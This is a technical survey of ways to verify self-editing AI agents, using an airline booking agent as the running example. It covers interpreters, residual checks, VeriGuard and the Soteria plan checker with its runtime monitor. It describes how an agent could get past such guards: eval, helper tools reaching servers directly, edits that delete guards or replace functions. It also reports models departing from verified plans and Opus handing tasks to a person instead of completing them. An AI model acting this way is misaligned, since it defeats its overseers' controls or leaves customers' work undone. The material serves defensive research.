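Some logics for machine code allow the frame rule only when the program doesn't modify any processor register that $R$ mentions. Jensen and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to check this condition for a program that may modify itself, because its text doesn't show everything it will do. They solve this by dividing up the registers with $*$, as they do memory. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a logic that states what a program may change.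 Its basic statement combines a condition before the run, a condition after it and a limit on the differences between the two states. A fact carries over automatically if it doesn't depend on anything the limit allows to change.

Proofs in these logics take a lot of work. Mazzucato and colleagues report that their logic has let engineers prove 1,013 properties of 615 cryptographic routines in 860,000 lines of proof, or about 850 lines per property. The logic supports self-modifying code, but the routines might not contain any. According to Touili and Ye, the method of Cai and colleagues also requires someone to annotate each program with invariants by hand.

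Such effort makes more sense for a component that will generate code for years. *SafeJIT* (2026) applies a separation logic to a just-in-time compiler and verifies it down to the individual instructions. The same proof rules cover the compiler's original instructions and those it generates. A proof of this kind is hard to justify for a helper tool that an agent will use once, unless the agent writes the proof along with the tool.

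### Putting the rules in the state

Model checking needs fewer hand-written invariants, because an algorithm explores a program's possible states. For a program that changes itself, the state has to include the current program. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* introduced a model for this, the self-modifying pushdown system. It is a tuple $(P, \Gamma, \Delta, \Delta_c)$, where $P$ is a finite set of program locations, $\Gamma$ the symbols that can be on the stack, $\Delta$ the ordinary rules for moving between locations, and $\Delta_c$ the rules that change other rules. At any moment the system is in a configuration

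$$(\langle p, w \rangle, \theta), \qquad \theta \subseteq \Delta \cup \Delta_c$$

where $p$ is the current location, $w$ the contents of the stack and $\theta$ the set of rules now in force. An ordinary rule changes $p$ and $w$ but leaves $\theta$ alone. A modifying rule moves to a new location and replaces one rule, $r_1$, with another, $r_2$:

$$\theta' = (\theta \setminus \{r_1\}) \cup \{r_2\}$$

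For the file-copying program, $r_1$ is "at location 2, push 9 and continue to location 4", and $r_2$ is "at location 2, go to location 9". At first $\theta$ contains $r_1$, so location 2 leads only to location 4. The overwriting instruction is a modifying rule that replaces $r_1$ with $r_2$. Because the model checker tracks $\theta$, it finds that location 2 can now lead to the file copy.

A system with $n$ rules can have up to $2^n$ different sets in force. One could translate it into an ordinary pushdown system, with a separate copy of each location for each set, and check that with existing tools, but the translated system is enormous. Touili and Ye wrote an algorithm that checks the self-modifying system directly. Their largest test used a randomly generated system with 10,180 ordinary rules and 16 modifying ones. The translation alone took almost 25 days, while the direct check took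 214 seconds. A more compact translation took about an hour, but the existing model checker then failed on its output. On the smallest systems, all the methods took a fraction of a second. The direct algorithm can still grow exponentially in the worst case because it also has to distinguish different values of $\theta$. None of the reported tests had more than 16 modifying rules.

For agents, the bigger limitation is that both $r_1$ and $r_2$ must be listed before the analysis begins. This suits a booking agent that responds to a failed step by choosing among known routes, such as retrying, asking a person or passing the request to another sub-agent, but not an agent that writes steps nobody has listed.

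### Keeping the interpreter fixed

A third approach is to avoid reasoning about changing code. *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs* proves that any self-modifying program can be rewritten as one that doesn't modify itself, and gives a way to construct it. The basic idea is the same as in an interpreter, a fixed program that reads another program as data and carries out its steps. When the other program changes, only the interpreter's data changes. Touili and Ye consider this work too abstract for practical use, and someone analyzing malware gains little from the conversion because the interpreter's data is still hard to understand. The airline is in a better position because it writes the interpreter and can build checks into it.

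Here is a simple interpreter that enforces the flown-check rule for cancellations:

```
cleared = empty set
while the plan has a next step:
    step = next step of the plan
    if step is cancel(r) and r is not in cleared:
        refuse the step and stop
    result = run(step)
    if step is flown(r) and result == "none":
        add r to cleared
```

The invariant is that every reservation in `cleared` has had a successful flown check, and that every cancellation so far came after such a check. Both parts are true at the start, when nothing has happened. The interpreter adds a reservation to `cleared` only after a successful check and runs a cancellation only for a reservation in `cleared`, so every step preserves the invariant. The proof doesn't depend on what the plan contains, so the agent can rewrite the plan between any two steps, as long as it can't write to `cleared` or to the interpreter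 and `run` gives it no other way to cancel.

One proof therefore covers every plan, including plans from a model that doesn't exist yet. Chang and Geng prove a general version for Mnemosyne. If models can only propose changes, and the gate records only those that satisfy a fixed set of constraints, the recorded state satisfies the constraints however faulty or deceptive the proposals are. In a test with five kinds of proposer, two systems that gave the proposers more authority each accepted 35 invalid changes. Mnemosyne accepted none of these and accepted the five valid ones. Chang and Geng concede that the theorem is simple if you trust the gate, and they have no machine-checked proof that changes can't bypass the gate in their Python code.

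However, the proof establishes only what the interpreter enforces. In one of Chang and Geng's examples, an agent reschedules a family's Thanksgiving plan after a flight delay. The new plan uses off-peak driving times for a trip that is now in rush hour, and it omits picking up Grandma. The gate can reject the first mistake only if someone has given it rush-hour driving times, and the second only if the pickup is recorded as an obligation.

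The interpreter also may not catch a bad plan until some of its steps have run. If the plan refunds a passenger and then tries to cancel without a flown check, the interpreter blocks the cancellation, but the refund has already gone out and the passenger still has a valid ticket. The interpreter also can't ensure that a plan does anything useful, since a plan with no steps satisfies the flown-check rule.

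A helper tool that contacts the airline's server directly would get past this interpreter, just as it gets past a formula that names only the cancel tool. So the interpreter has to control the helper's access to the server as well as the order of the plan's steps.

### When the agent can edit anything

If one edit could replace the tool graph with any other graph, the inductive step would fail for every requirement that some graph violates, because some edit would produce that graph. The harness can still protect the requirement by computing the new graph first and adopting it only if it meets the requirement. For the privacy rule, this works even if the agent rewrites the whole graph at once, because searching a finite graph always determines whether it has a path from A to C.

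Testing the result is harder if the edit contains arbitrary code and the requirement concerns what that code will do. Rice's theorem then applies, so the harness must sometimes refuse safe code or control what the code does as it runs. Limiting the agent to edits would not help. Morse (2018), in *Pure Infinitely Self-Modifying Code is Realizable and Turing-complete*, describes a machine whose instructions only modify other instructions, and shows that it can carry out any computation. Becker and colleagues note that graph rules like theirs are equally powerful, so no algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether some sequence of edits leads to a forbidden graph. An inductive proof can still succeed for a particular set, as it did for the shuttles, because it doesn't have to predict which sequence will occur.

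All of these methods fail if the agent can edit the part of the harness that enforces the requirement. The agent could delete a guard, or replace the interpreter with a program that the interpreter's proof does not cover. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a program can rewrite all of its own source, some sequence of changes can rewrite any section that encodes a safety rule, and the same is true of the code that evaluates proposed changes. To preserve a rule unconditionally, both the mechanism that enforces it and the software that checks the proofs must be outside the program's write access.

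*PACE* (2026) describes an agent with a partly restricted edit language. Some edits have to follow a template, such as changing a numerical setting or the number of retries. Properties of these edits are easy to prove because the template limits the possible results. For other edits, such as adding a step in which the agent verifies its own answer, the agent may write any Python code that has the expected inputs and outputs. The harness checks the syntax and tests whether the change improves the agent's performance, but this doesn't prove that an invariant holds. When the agent submits an edit, the harness also discards it if it tries to change or delete the two functions through which the agent calls its language model. However, running Python code can replace functions in its own process, so if the new code runs in the same process as those two functions, an edit could pass the check and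 replace them later.

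## Dividing the checking between design time and run time

The proof for the interpreter that enforces the flown-check rule is finished before any plan exists, but the interpreter still has to test each cancellation as the agent runs. Staged verification deliberately splits checking this way. Developers prove early whatever depends only on the parts they already have, and work out the condition that the missing parts must satisfy. This condition is the residual check, which the harness applies when the missing code or data arrives. For the booking agent, the missing part might be a helper tool that the agent has yet to write, or the name of a tool that the model will choose after reading a customer's message.

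### Calls that the program text doesn't show

How much developers can prove early depends on how much of a program's behavior is visible in its text. A plan could call a tool in any of these ways:

```
cancel(r)
tools[name](r)
eval(text)
```

The call `cancel(r)` names its target, but `tools[name](r)` looks up a tool by a name that the program obtains while running, which is a form of reflection. JavaScript's `eval` runs text as code. Static analysis usually begins with a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others, and it can't complete that map for `tools[name](r)` or `eval`.

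For the lookup, the analysis can assume the plan might call any tool in the table. This is safe but pessimistic, since every line with a lookup then counts as a possible cancellation. For `eval` there is no table, and the code it runs might even replace the `cancel` function. *Reflection Analysis for Java* describes a way to narrow the possibilities by tracing which objects can reach a reflective call. Tracing helps when the name is written elsewhere in the program, but in an agent the name often comes from a language model and doesn't appear in the program's text.

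In *The Eval that Men Do*, Richards, Hammer and colleagues measured how common `eval` was on the web in March 2011. They loaded the 10,000 most popular websites in a browser that recorded what the JavaScript did, and also browsed the top 100 by hand. `eval` ran on 82 percent of the top 100 and on half of the larger set, for a total of 550,358 recorded calls. The median call performed four operations, while the largest performed about 1.4 million. Only 7 to 8 percent of calls changed global variables.

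Much of this use was unnecessary. In the sessions run by hand, 76 percent of the strings passed to `eval` belonged to categories that ordinary language features could replace. A programmer who writes `eval("Resource.message_" + input)` to pick a message can write `Resource["message_" + input]` instead, which reads a message but can't run arbitrary code. *Eval begone!* describes a tool that helps programmers make these replacements. The data come from the web of 2011 and don't show how often agents write `eval` now, but the replacements still work.

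Java has similar problems. Landman, Serebrenik and Vinju (2017), in *Challenges for static analysis of Java reflection*, concluded that an analysis can't ignore reflection in 78 percent of the projects they examined. Reflection may not be the largest gap, though. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020) compared Java call graphs with recordings of the programs running. Standard analyses found a median of 88 percent of the recorded behavior. The best support for dynamic features raised this to 94 percent but made the analysis much slower. Most of the misses came from objects handled by non-Java code and from calls the Java runtime makes itself.

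The gap was far larger on Android. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) reports that 13 analyzers tested on 1,000 apps missed, on average, 61 percent of the methods that ran. Many of these methods have no visible caller. For example, when an app calls `execute` on a background task, the Android framework runs the task's `doInBackground` method, which nothing in the app's code calls.

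For static analysis, agents probably resemble Android apps more than ordinary Java programs. The harness calls the agent's helper tools when the model requests them, so an analyzer that covers only the agent's code finds no calls to them. Developers can reduce this problem by configuring the analyzer to treat every registered tool as a possible entry point.

### Sound, unsound and "soundy" analyses

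An analysis is sound if its result covers every possible execution. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto, reported that its authors knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that didn't make deliberately unsound choices. A common choice is to treat `eval` as if it did nothing, unless the analysis can work out its string argument in advance. Assuming instead that `eval` could do anything can make the results too vague to use. The manifesto proposed the word "soundy" for analyses that cover most language features fully and knowingly skip a few. It defended these analyses as useful, but asked researchers to say what they had skipped and to measure how much it mattered.

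Samhi and colleagues found that, nine years later, papers often mentioned the omissions in a formulaic way without acknowledging their scale. They want researchers to pause work on making call graphs more precise until the graphs miss less.

Both positions are reasonable for their own purposes. A programmer loses a few seconds if an editor's autocomplete misses a function, but if an admission check skips `eval`, an agent can cancel an unchecked reservation through `eval` and the check will report no violation. The agent doesn't need to intend this, because a model whose direct cancellation was rejected may try another way of writing it.

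The airline can refuse any plan that contains `eval`, because the agent can rewrite the plan. A browser maker can't do the same, since that rule would have broken half the popular web in 2011. If a plan has to generate code, the language can require it to build the code from structured pieces instead of text. *Information Flow Analysis for a Dynamically Typed Functional Language with Staged Metaprogramming* (2013) presents a static analysis for such a language and proves the analysis sound.

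### Checking only the part that was missing

Refusing `eval` doesn't solve the problem of checking a helper tool that the agent hasn't written yet. *Staged Information Flow for JavaScript* (Chugh, Meister and colleagues, 2009) deals with the same problem on web pages, which often load advertisements and libraries from other companies. A malicious script could read private information on the page, or send the visitor to another site by changing the browser's address bar. Only the page's own code is available for analysis in advance.

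Their method also suits a plan with a missing helper. In this one, the agent asks a hotel about rooms along a passenger's route and sends a summary of the passenger's file to the airline's own office:

```
file   = readfile(customer)
note   = summarize(file)
office = "desk@airline.example"
offer  = helper(route)
email(hotel, offer)
email(office, note)
```

Suppose the helper can read and change the plan's variables, as code run by `eval` often can. The privacy rule forbids sending customer data to the hotel.

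The static pass follows the data through the known lines. `file` contains customer data, so `note` does too. `note` goes only to the airline's office, which is allowed, while `offer` goes to the hotel. The known lines therefore comply, as long as the helper doesn't interfere.

The analysis turns "doesn't interfere" into a residual policy. The helper must not read `file` or `note`, since its answer goes to the hotel. It must not change `office`, or the summary could go to a stranger. It also must not call `readfile` or replace the `email` function.

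When the helper arrives, the harness searches the helper's text for these forbidden uses. It doesn't have to analyze the plan again or work out what the helper computes. If the helper loads more code, the harness treats the helper as known code and derives a new residual policy for whatever is still missing. Chugh and colleagues found that residual checks on large real websites were orders of magnitude faster than checking all the code.

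A check of this kind is only as reliable as its model of the language. JavaScript code can often access a variable without spelling out its name, for instance by joining "no" and "te" at run time. The check must reject code that computes names this way or assume that it reads every variable. It will also reject some harmless helpers, such as one that reads `note` to measure its length and then discards the result.

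Agents are harder to check than a fixed web page because they can also edit the known part. Suppose the agent adds `copy = note` before the call to the helper. The old residual policy doesn't mention `copy`, so a helper that reads `copy` would pass and could send the summary to the hotel. The harness should therefore store each residual policy with the exact version of the plan it came from, and derive a new policy after every edit to that plan.

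### Proving the policy instead of the plan

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar et al., 2025) avoids this dependence on the plan by verifying only the code that judges the agent's actions. Before the agent runs, a language model turns a safety request in plain English into a policy, a Python function that allows or denies an action. The model also writes conditions that the function must satisfy. The system lists ambiguities in the request and asks the user to resolve them; if no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading. It then generates tests and revises the function until the tests pass or it reaches a limit on attempts.

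Finally, Nagini, an automatic verifier for Python, tries to prove a Hoare triple about the policy function $p$. For a refund limit, the triple could be

$$\{\text{amount} \geq 0\}\quad p\quad \{\text{allow} \Rightarrow \text{amount} \leq \text{limit}\}$$

If the proof fails, the error goes back to the language model for another attempt. Once the agent is running, the system passes each proposed action to $p$ before carrying it out.

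This proof covers every plan, like the proof about the interpreter, so the harness doesn't have to start again after an edit the way it did with the residual policy. The drawback is that $p$, like the interpreter, stops a bad plan only after part of it has run, whereas a helper that fails its residual check never runs.

The proof also doesn't ensure that $p$ receives the right arguments, because a language model fills them in from the agent's data. If the model reads a refund of \$500 as \$50, $p$ will allow a refund that breaks the rule, even though $p$ itself is correct. Miculicich and colleagues use a model for this step because an agent's data may be unstructured. The booking agent's refund tool already receives the amount as a number, so its harness can pass that number directly to $p$. The conditions also come from a language model, and the guarantee depends on the user checking that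 they express what the user meant.

The experiments are better evidence for VeriGuard as a whole than for the value of its proof. On a benchmark of attacks on agents, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, 51.9 percent of attacks succeeded without a defense and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A simpler defense, which asked a language model whether each action complied, also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2 percent of its tasks, compared with 63.3 percent under VeriGuard. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. A proof could still matter for rare inputs that neither the tests nor the benchmark included, but this experiment couldn't detect that.

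### A formula that survives a change of numbers

Other requirements concern how often an agent succeeds. Suppose the airline wants at least 92 percent of rebookings to work, and each rebooking has three steps: finding a seat, reserving it and taking payment. If their success rates are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and each rate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the rate for the whole plan is

$$R = p_1\,p_2\,p_3$$

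With rates of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, $R$ is about 0.922, so the plan passes. The agent then proposes replacing the payment tool with one that succeeds 93 percent of the time. This would lower $R$ to about 0.902, so the harness rejects the edit.

The harness didn't have to analyze the plan again to reach this answer. In parametric verification, developers leave uncertain or changeable probabilities as symbols, compute a formula once, and insert new numbers later. They can also rearrange the formula to get a residual check for the payment tool alone:

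$$p_3 \geq \frac{0.92}{0.99 \times 0.98} \approx 0.9483$$

Real plans have branches and loops, which developers can model as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. A probabilistic model checker calculates the probability of eventually reaching a state such as "rebooked". Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli (2011) argue in *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* that ordinary model-checking tools are too slow to run unchanged inside a working system. Deriving a formula for this probability may also be slow, but developers can do it in advance, and evaluating the formula at run time takes much less work.

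A formula can also show which change would matter most. *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time*, by Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi, combines checking during operation with this kind of sensitivity analysis. In the rebooking plan, $\partial R / \partial p_3 = p_1 p_2 \approx 0.97$, so if the payment tool's success rate falls by one percentage point, the whole plan's rate falls by about 0.97 points, which is more than its margin of 0.17 points.

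The formula applies only while the plan keeps the same structure. Suppose the agent keeps the 93 percent payment tool but adds a second payment tool to use if the first fails. With a success rate of $p_4$ for the second tool in those cases, the formula becomes

$$R' = p_1\,p_2\,\bigl(p_3 + (1 - p_3)\,p_4\bigr)$$

If the second tool also succeeds 93 percent of the time, $R'$ is about 0.965 and the edit passes. But $p_4$ has to be the rate among payments that have already failed once. If most failures come from expired cards, the second tool will usually fail too, and the true result will be closer to 0.902.

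### Estimating success rates from past runs

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) estimates the required probabilities by watching the agent. The system records each tool call as a move between states that a developer has defined, such as "understanding the bug" and "trying a fix". It counts how often each move occurs and uses the counts to update a Markov decision process, which extends a Markov chain by separating the agent's choices from their uncertain outcomes. The model checker Storm then calculates quantities such as the maximum probability of success and the minimum expected number of steps.

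Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which fixes bugs. The learned model might show that after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75 percent of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25 percent. If the expected number of steps becomes very high, the agent may be stuck in a loop, and AgentGuard can alert a person or stop the run. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani doesn't report how accurate its predictions are.

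Success frequencies measured before an agent is edited can be misleading afterward. Suppose the old payment tool succeeded in 1,900 of 2,000 attempts, and its replacement succeeds in 93 of its first 100. If the harness keeps a single count for "payment", the estimate is 1,993 out of 2,100, or 0.949. This is above the required 0.9483, so the harness would accept the replacement, even though its own rate of 0.93 is too low.

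The harness detects when an edit happens, so it can start a new count for the new tool. It may also have to discard other counts, because a new tool description or a changed plan can send harder cases to a tool whose code hasn't changed. If the agent invents a new kind of step, AgentGuard's developer must also add it to the model, because the states are defined by hand.

Starting again leaves little evidence. Even if a new tool succeeds in 95 of its first 100 attempts, a 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.89 to 0.98. If the other two rates are treated as exact, the success rate of the whole plan could be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.95. The airline would need roughly 60,000 attempts to distinguish a true rate of 0.95 from the required 0.9483. FACT, a method developed by Calinescu, Rafiq and colleagues, checks Markov models using confidence intervals instead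 of single estimates, so its results include this uncertainty. When an agent edits itself several times a day, there will often be too little data to tell whether the plan meets its requirement. The airline could then require a larger margin, or test the new tool on many recorded requests before using it.

Success rates are also the wrong measure for requirements that must hold every time. An agent that checks for flown flights before 99.9 percent of cancellations still violates the flown-check rule in the rest, and someone can deliberately trigger the failure by repeating the unusual request that causes it.

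### Plan templates with gaps to fill

Another way to reduce the work after an edit is to let the agent assemble plans from templates that developers have already verified. A template fixes the order of the important steps and leaves gaps for the agent to fill:

```
cancel_and_refund(r, notify):
    if flown(r) == "none":
        cancel(r)
        refund(r)
        lookup(r)
        notify(r)
```

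Developers can prove once that this template satisfies the flown-check and read-back rules for every reservation `r`, provided that each tool call finishes and that `notify` changes no reservation and issues no refund. Whenever the agent supplies a new `notify` tool, the harness checks only that condition and whatever the privacy and budget rules require of the tool.

Templates can also come with formulas. *Efficient Parametric Model Checking Using Domain Knowledge* derives formulas once for each common software pattern, such as trying several services in order until one works, and reuses them in models of whole systems. For two services with costs $c_1$ and $c_2$, where the first succeeds with probability $p_1$, the expected cost is $c_1 + (1 - p_1)c_2$. For service-based systems and layered web applications, reusing formulas cut analysis time by several orders of magnitude compared with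 earlier parametric methods. The approach should also work for agents whose plans repeat a few patterns, though these tests didn't include agents.

Templates, like edits, can be unsafe in combination even if each is safe alone. If two templates each make at most ten model calls, running one after the other can make up to twenty, which may exceed the budget. The harness therefore has to check combinations of templates as well as the gaps. Some requests will fit no template, and the agent's new plan will then need a full check.

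### Running ahead while verification proceeds

A check during a run delays every step that waits for its result. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied checks in which language models review each other's outputs. These reviews are not proofs, and a single one could multiply a step's running time by up to 28.9 and its cost by up to 53.2.

Sherlock therefore checks only some steps. To decide which, Ro and colleagues introduced faults into more than 100 generated workflows and observed which faults spoiled the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Among the middle steps, those that combined many inputs were the most vulnerable. Sherlock prioritizes steps in that order. The rule depends only on the shape of the graph, so it also works for a workflow that a model has just generated.

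Sherlock also lets later steps begin before a check finishes. If a check takes 10 seconds and the next two steps take 4 and 5, running the steps after the check takes 19 seconds in total. If the steps run during the check and the output passes, everything finishes in 10. If the check changes the output, Sherlock discards the later results and reruns the steps from the corrected output, which brings the total back to 19 seconds. When outputs pass 80 percent of the time, the average is 11.8 seconds, and one run in five executes the two steps twice.

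In tests on reasoning, mathematics and programming, running ahead of the checks reduced the average time to a fully checked answer by 22 to 49 percent. The gain depends on how often checks leave outputs unchanged. For tasks that used tools, some checking methods kept the original output only 10 to 13 percent of the time, so most of the work done before the check finished would be wasted.

For tool use and instruction following, Sherlock keeps the results of later steps even when a check has changed the output, if the old and new texts are similar enough in wording. This saves time but is dangerous when a requirement is exact, since "refund \$50" and "refund \$500" have almost the same wording. An airline that used this method would have to compare amounts, addresses and reservation numbers exactly.

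Rolling back works for Sherlock because it can discard text that a model has produced. But a rollback can't recall an email, and reversing a refund means asking the passenger for the money back. If the booking agent cancels a reservation while the flown check is still running, a failed check comes too late to prevent the cancellation.

The agent can look up fares or draft an email while it waits, as long as the harness holds back the cancellation and the email until the check passes. Steps that need the result of a held action, such as a refund that requires proof of cancellation, have to wait too. Even reading can have irreversible effects when it involves an outsider. For example, a search on a hotel's website may reveal where a passenger is going, and the agent can't undo that disclosure. The harness therefore needs a list of tools that are safe to run early. A helper that the agent has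 just written should stay off the list until someone has established what it can access.

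## Checking a generated plan before it runs

When a request fits none of the verified templates, the agent has to write a plan that nobody has checked. The harness can check the whole plan before the first tool call. Several systems do this in much the same way. The agent writes the plan in a restricted language without features such as `eval`, a translator turns it into a formal model, and a verifier tests the model against the requirements. If the plan fails, the harness sends the agent an error message, ideally with a counterexample (a possible run that would break a requirement). The agent repairs the plan and resubmits it, up to a fixed number of attempts.

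A rejected plan hasn't touched any reservation, whereas a plan that the interpreter stops partway may already have paid a refund.

### How Soteria represents a plan

Soteria, the plan checker that He and colleagues published in November 2026, represents a plan as a guarded transition system, a directed graph whose nodes, called states, are stages of the work. Each transition from one state to another performs at most one action, such as calling a tool, running another plan or asking a language model a question. A transition may have a guard, a condition that the data collected so far must meet before the transition can happen. A plan ends in an accepting state if it has finished the job, or in a halting state if it can't safely continue.

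Suppose a customer wants to cancel a reservation, and the airline allows this only within 24 hours of booking and only if the passenger hasn't flown any of the flights. He and colleagues give an example of a faulty plan for this request. With the tools renamed to match the booking agent's, it looks like this:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = lookup(rid);             go to CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = hours(resv.booked, now);  go to CHECK_RULES
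CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24:                   go to DO_CANCEL
              otherwise:                      go to NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel(rid);                    go to DONE
```

`DONE` is an accepting state and `NOT_PERMITTED` is a halting state. The plan checks the age of the booking but not whether the passenger has flown.

### What the verifier has to prove

For each state $s$, the verifier computes a formula $\Sigma(s)$, called the symbolic state. It describes all the variable values with which the plan could arrive at $s$. At the start, $\Sigma$ contains only the plan's own precondition, here that `rid` is a valid reservation number. Each transition then adds what its guard and its action establish:

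$$\Sigma_{s \to s'} = \Sigma(s) \wedge \text{guard} \wedge \text{facts from the action}$$

If the action is a tool call, the new fact is the tool's postcondition, because the verifier doesn't call any tools and has to rely on their contracts. When several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". Writing $P_a$ for the precondition of tool $a$ and $Q_a$ for its postcondition, the symbolic state just before the cancellation is

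$$\Sigma(\text{DO\_CANCEL}) = \text{valid}(\text{rid}) \wedge Q_{\text{lookup}} \wedge Q_{\text{hours}} \wedge \text{hrs} \leq 24$$

The verifier uses these formulas to check contracts, progress and policy. For contracts, it must show that every tool call satisfies the tool's precondition. If a transition from $s$ with guard $g$ calls tool $a$ on arguments $x$, the condition is

$$\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow P_a(x)$$

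Progress means that the plan can't get stuck. Every state before the end must be reachable with some values, so $\Sigma(s)$ can't be a contradiction. At a state with guards $g_1, \ldots, g_n$, at least one guard must always be true:

$$\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow (g_1 \vee \cdots \vee g_n)$$

The cancellation plan passes, since a booking is either at most 24 hours old or older. If the agent had written `hrs < 24` for one branch and `hrs > 24` for the other, a booking exactly 24 hours old would match neither branch, and the verifier would reject the plan.

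The policy check covers rules about the whole trace, such as the flown-check rule, but variable values alone don't record earlier actions. Soteria therefore adds a ghost state, a set of records that exist only in the proof. A counter numbers the actions, and a log for each tool named in a rule stores the step number, arguments and result of every call. "Before" in a formula then becomes a comparison of step numbers. The formula must hold at the end of every path, including paths that halt. Soteria passes all these conditions to Dafny, an automatic program verifier.

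### Rejecting and repairing the cancellation plan

In terms of the logs, the flown-check rule is

$$\forall i.\ \exists j.\ F_j.\text{step} < C_i.\text{step} \,\wedge\, F_j.\text{rid} = C_i.\text{rid} \,\wedge\, F_j.\text{result} = \text{none}$$

where $C_i$ ranges over the logged cancellations and $F_j$ over the logged flown checks. At `NOT_PERMITTED` both logs are empty, so the rule holds. At `DONE` there is one cancellation and no flown check, so no $F_j$ exists and the rule fails. Dafny reports the error, and Soteria sends the agent a message that identifies the broken rule.

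The obvious repair is to insert `f = flown(rid)` after the lookup. The plan would still fail, because the tool can return something other than "none" and the plan would cancel anyway. The agent has to use the answer as well:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = lookup(rid);             go to CHECK_FLOWN
CHECK_FLOWN:  f = flown(rid);                 go to CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = hours(resv.booked, now);  go to CHECK_RULES
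CHECK_RULES:  if f == "none" and hrs <= 24:   go to DO_CANCEL
              otherwise:                      go to NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel(rid);                    go to DONE
```

Now $\Sigma(\text{DO\_CANCEL})$ includes $f = \text{none}$. Counting from zero, the flown check is step 1 and the cancellation is step 3. Both use the same `rid`, so the rule holds on every path.

In the main experiments, the agent could retry up to eight times. If no version passed, Soteria ran the best partly verified plan and warned the model about the rules Soteria couldn't prove. An airline that wants to run only verified plans would instead have to refuse the request or pass it to a person.

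### Running the plan under a monitor

A fully verified plan doesn't guarantee a compliant run, because in Soteria's usual mode a language model carries out the plan and may depart from it. The model receives a list of the remaining steps, which gets shorter as results arrive, but it can choose any tool.

Soteria therefore puts a monitor in front of every tool call. The monitor adds the proposed call to the trace so far and evaluates the rules on the actual values, which is fast because it needs no prover. If the call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and gives the reason, and the model can look in the plan for another route. After each call, the monitor checks the result against the tool's postcondition. If the result violates the postcondition, the monitor stops the task, because the proof relied on a false assumption.

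A strict mode is also available for high-stakes work. It accepts only fully verified plans and allows only the calls the plan permits at its current state. He and colleagues describe a strict run of the repaired cancellation plan in which the model tries to cancel immediately after the lookup. The harness refuses and lists the available action. The model then performs the flown check, finds that the booking is 12 hours old, and cancels. Strict mode would also refuse a harmless lookup of a second reservation the customer had asked about, which the usual mode would allow.

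The verified plan also helps with rules such as the read-back rule, which a monitor can't enforce by blocking. The verifier accepts a plan only if every write is later followed by the required lookup on every path, so the model can see from the list of remaining steps that the lookup is still due.

### What Soteria achieved

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 for the airline desk, 114 for an online shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, databases and office software. They used four language models and compared Soteria with four baselines. One baseline had no enforcement. NeMo Guardrails used a language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts checked written rules as the agent ran.

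No run with Soteria broke a rule, so conformance was 100 percent for every model and benchmark. The highest conformance for any baseline was 93 percent. The table shows success rates, meaning the percentage of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule. Each cell lists the best baseline first and Soteria second.

| Model | Airline | Online shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
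| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

The perfect conformance is not very surprising, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that the experiment uses for scoring, and He and colleagues corrected some of those formulas while auditing the results. The success rates are more informative, though part of the gain has little to do with safety. Without a plan, Opus often gathered everything it needed for an exchange in the online shop and then transferred the customer to a person. It made the expected change in only 57 percent of the tasks that required one. With a plan that specified which change to make and when, it made the change in all of them.

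Two results are less favorable to Soteria. On Toolathlon, if rule-breaking runs count as completed, Haiku completed 9.3 percent of tasks with Soteria and 16.3 percent with no enforcement, while Opus completed 18.6 percent with Soteria and 30.2 percent without. He and colleagues also repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three retries for each plan. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8 percent and AgentSpec's was 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. But AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run of the benchmark, and Soteria had none.

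Soteria usually costs more than the baselines on conversational tasks because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task cost 12.5 cents with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 3.1 to 3.6 cents for the baselines, and 80 cents with Opus, compared with 32 to 34 cents. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria was cheaper than every baseline for three of the four models.

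He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks to find out which mattered. With an unverified plan, GPT-5.4-mini broke 13 rules and Gemini broke 27. Verifying the plan reduced these counts to 10 and 24, and adding reusable sub-plans changed them to 12 and 22. Adding the monitor brought both to zero. It also produced the largest gains in success, from 50 to 60 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38 to 62 percent for Gemini. Verification alone had raised success by two points for GPT-5.4-mini and not at all for Gemini. The experiment didn't test the monitor with unverified plans, so it doesn't show how much verification adds once a monitor is in place.

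Sub-plans made verification succeed more often. A sub-plan covers one standard procedure, such as a refund, and has its own contract. Soteria verifies it separately and then treats it as a single tool call in larger plans. Using GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria verified 38 of 60 plans without sub-plans and 65 of 68 with them. The median plan shrank from 11 states to 8. The remaining failures were mostly syntax errors, which are easier for a model to fix than a badly designed plan. Nearly all the plans passed, but the model still broke 12 rules without the monitor, so most of those violations probably came from departing from the plan.

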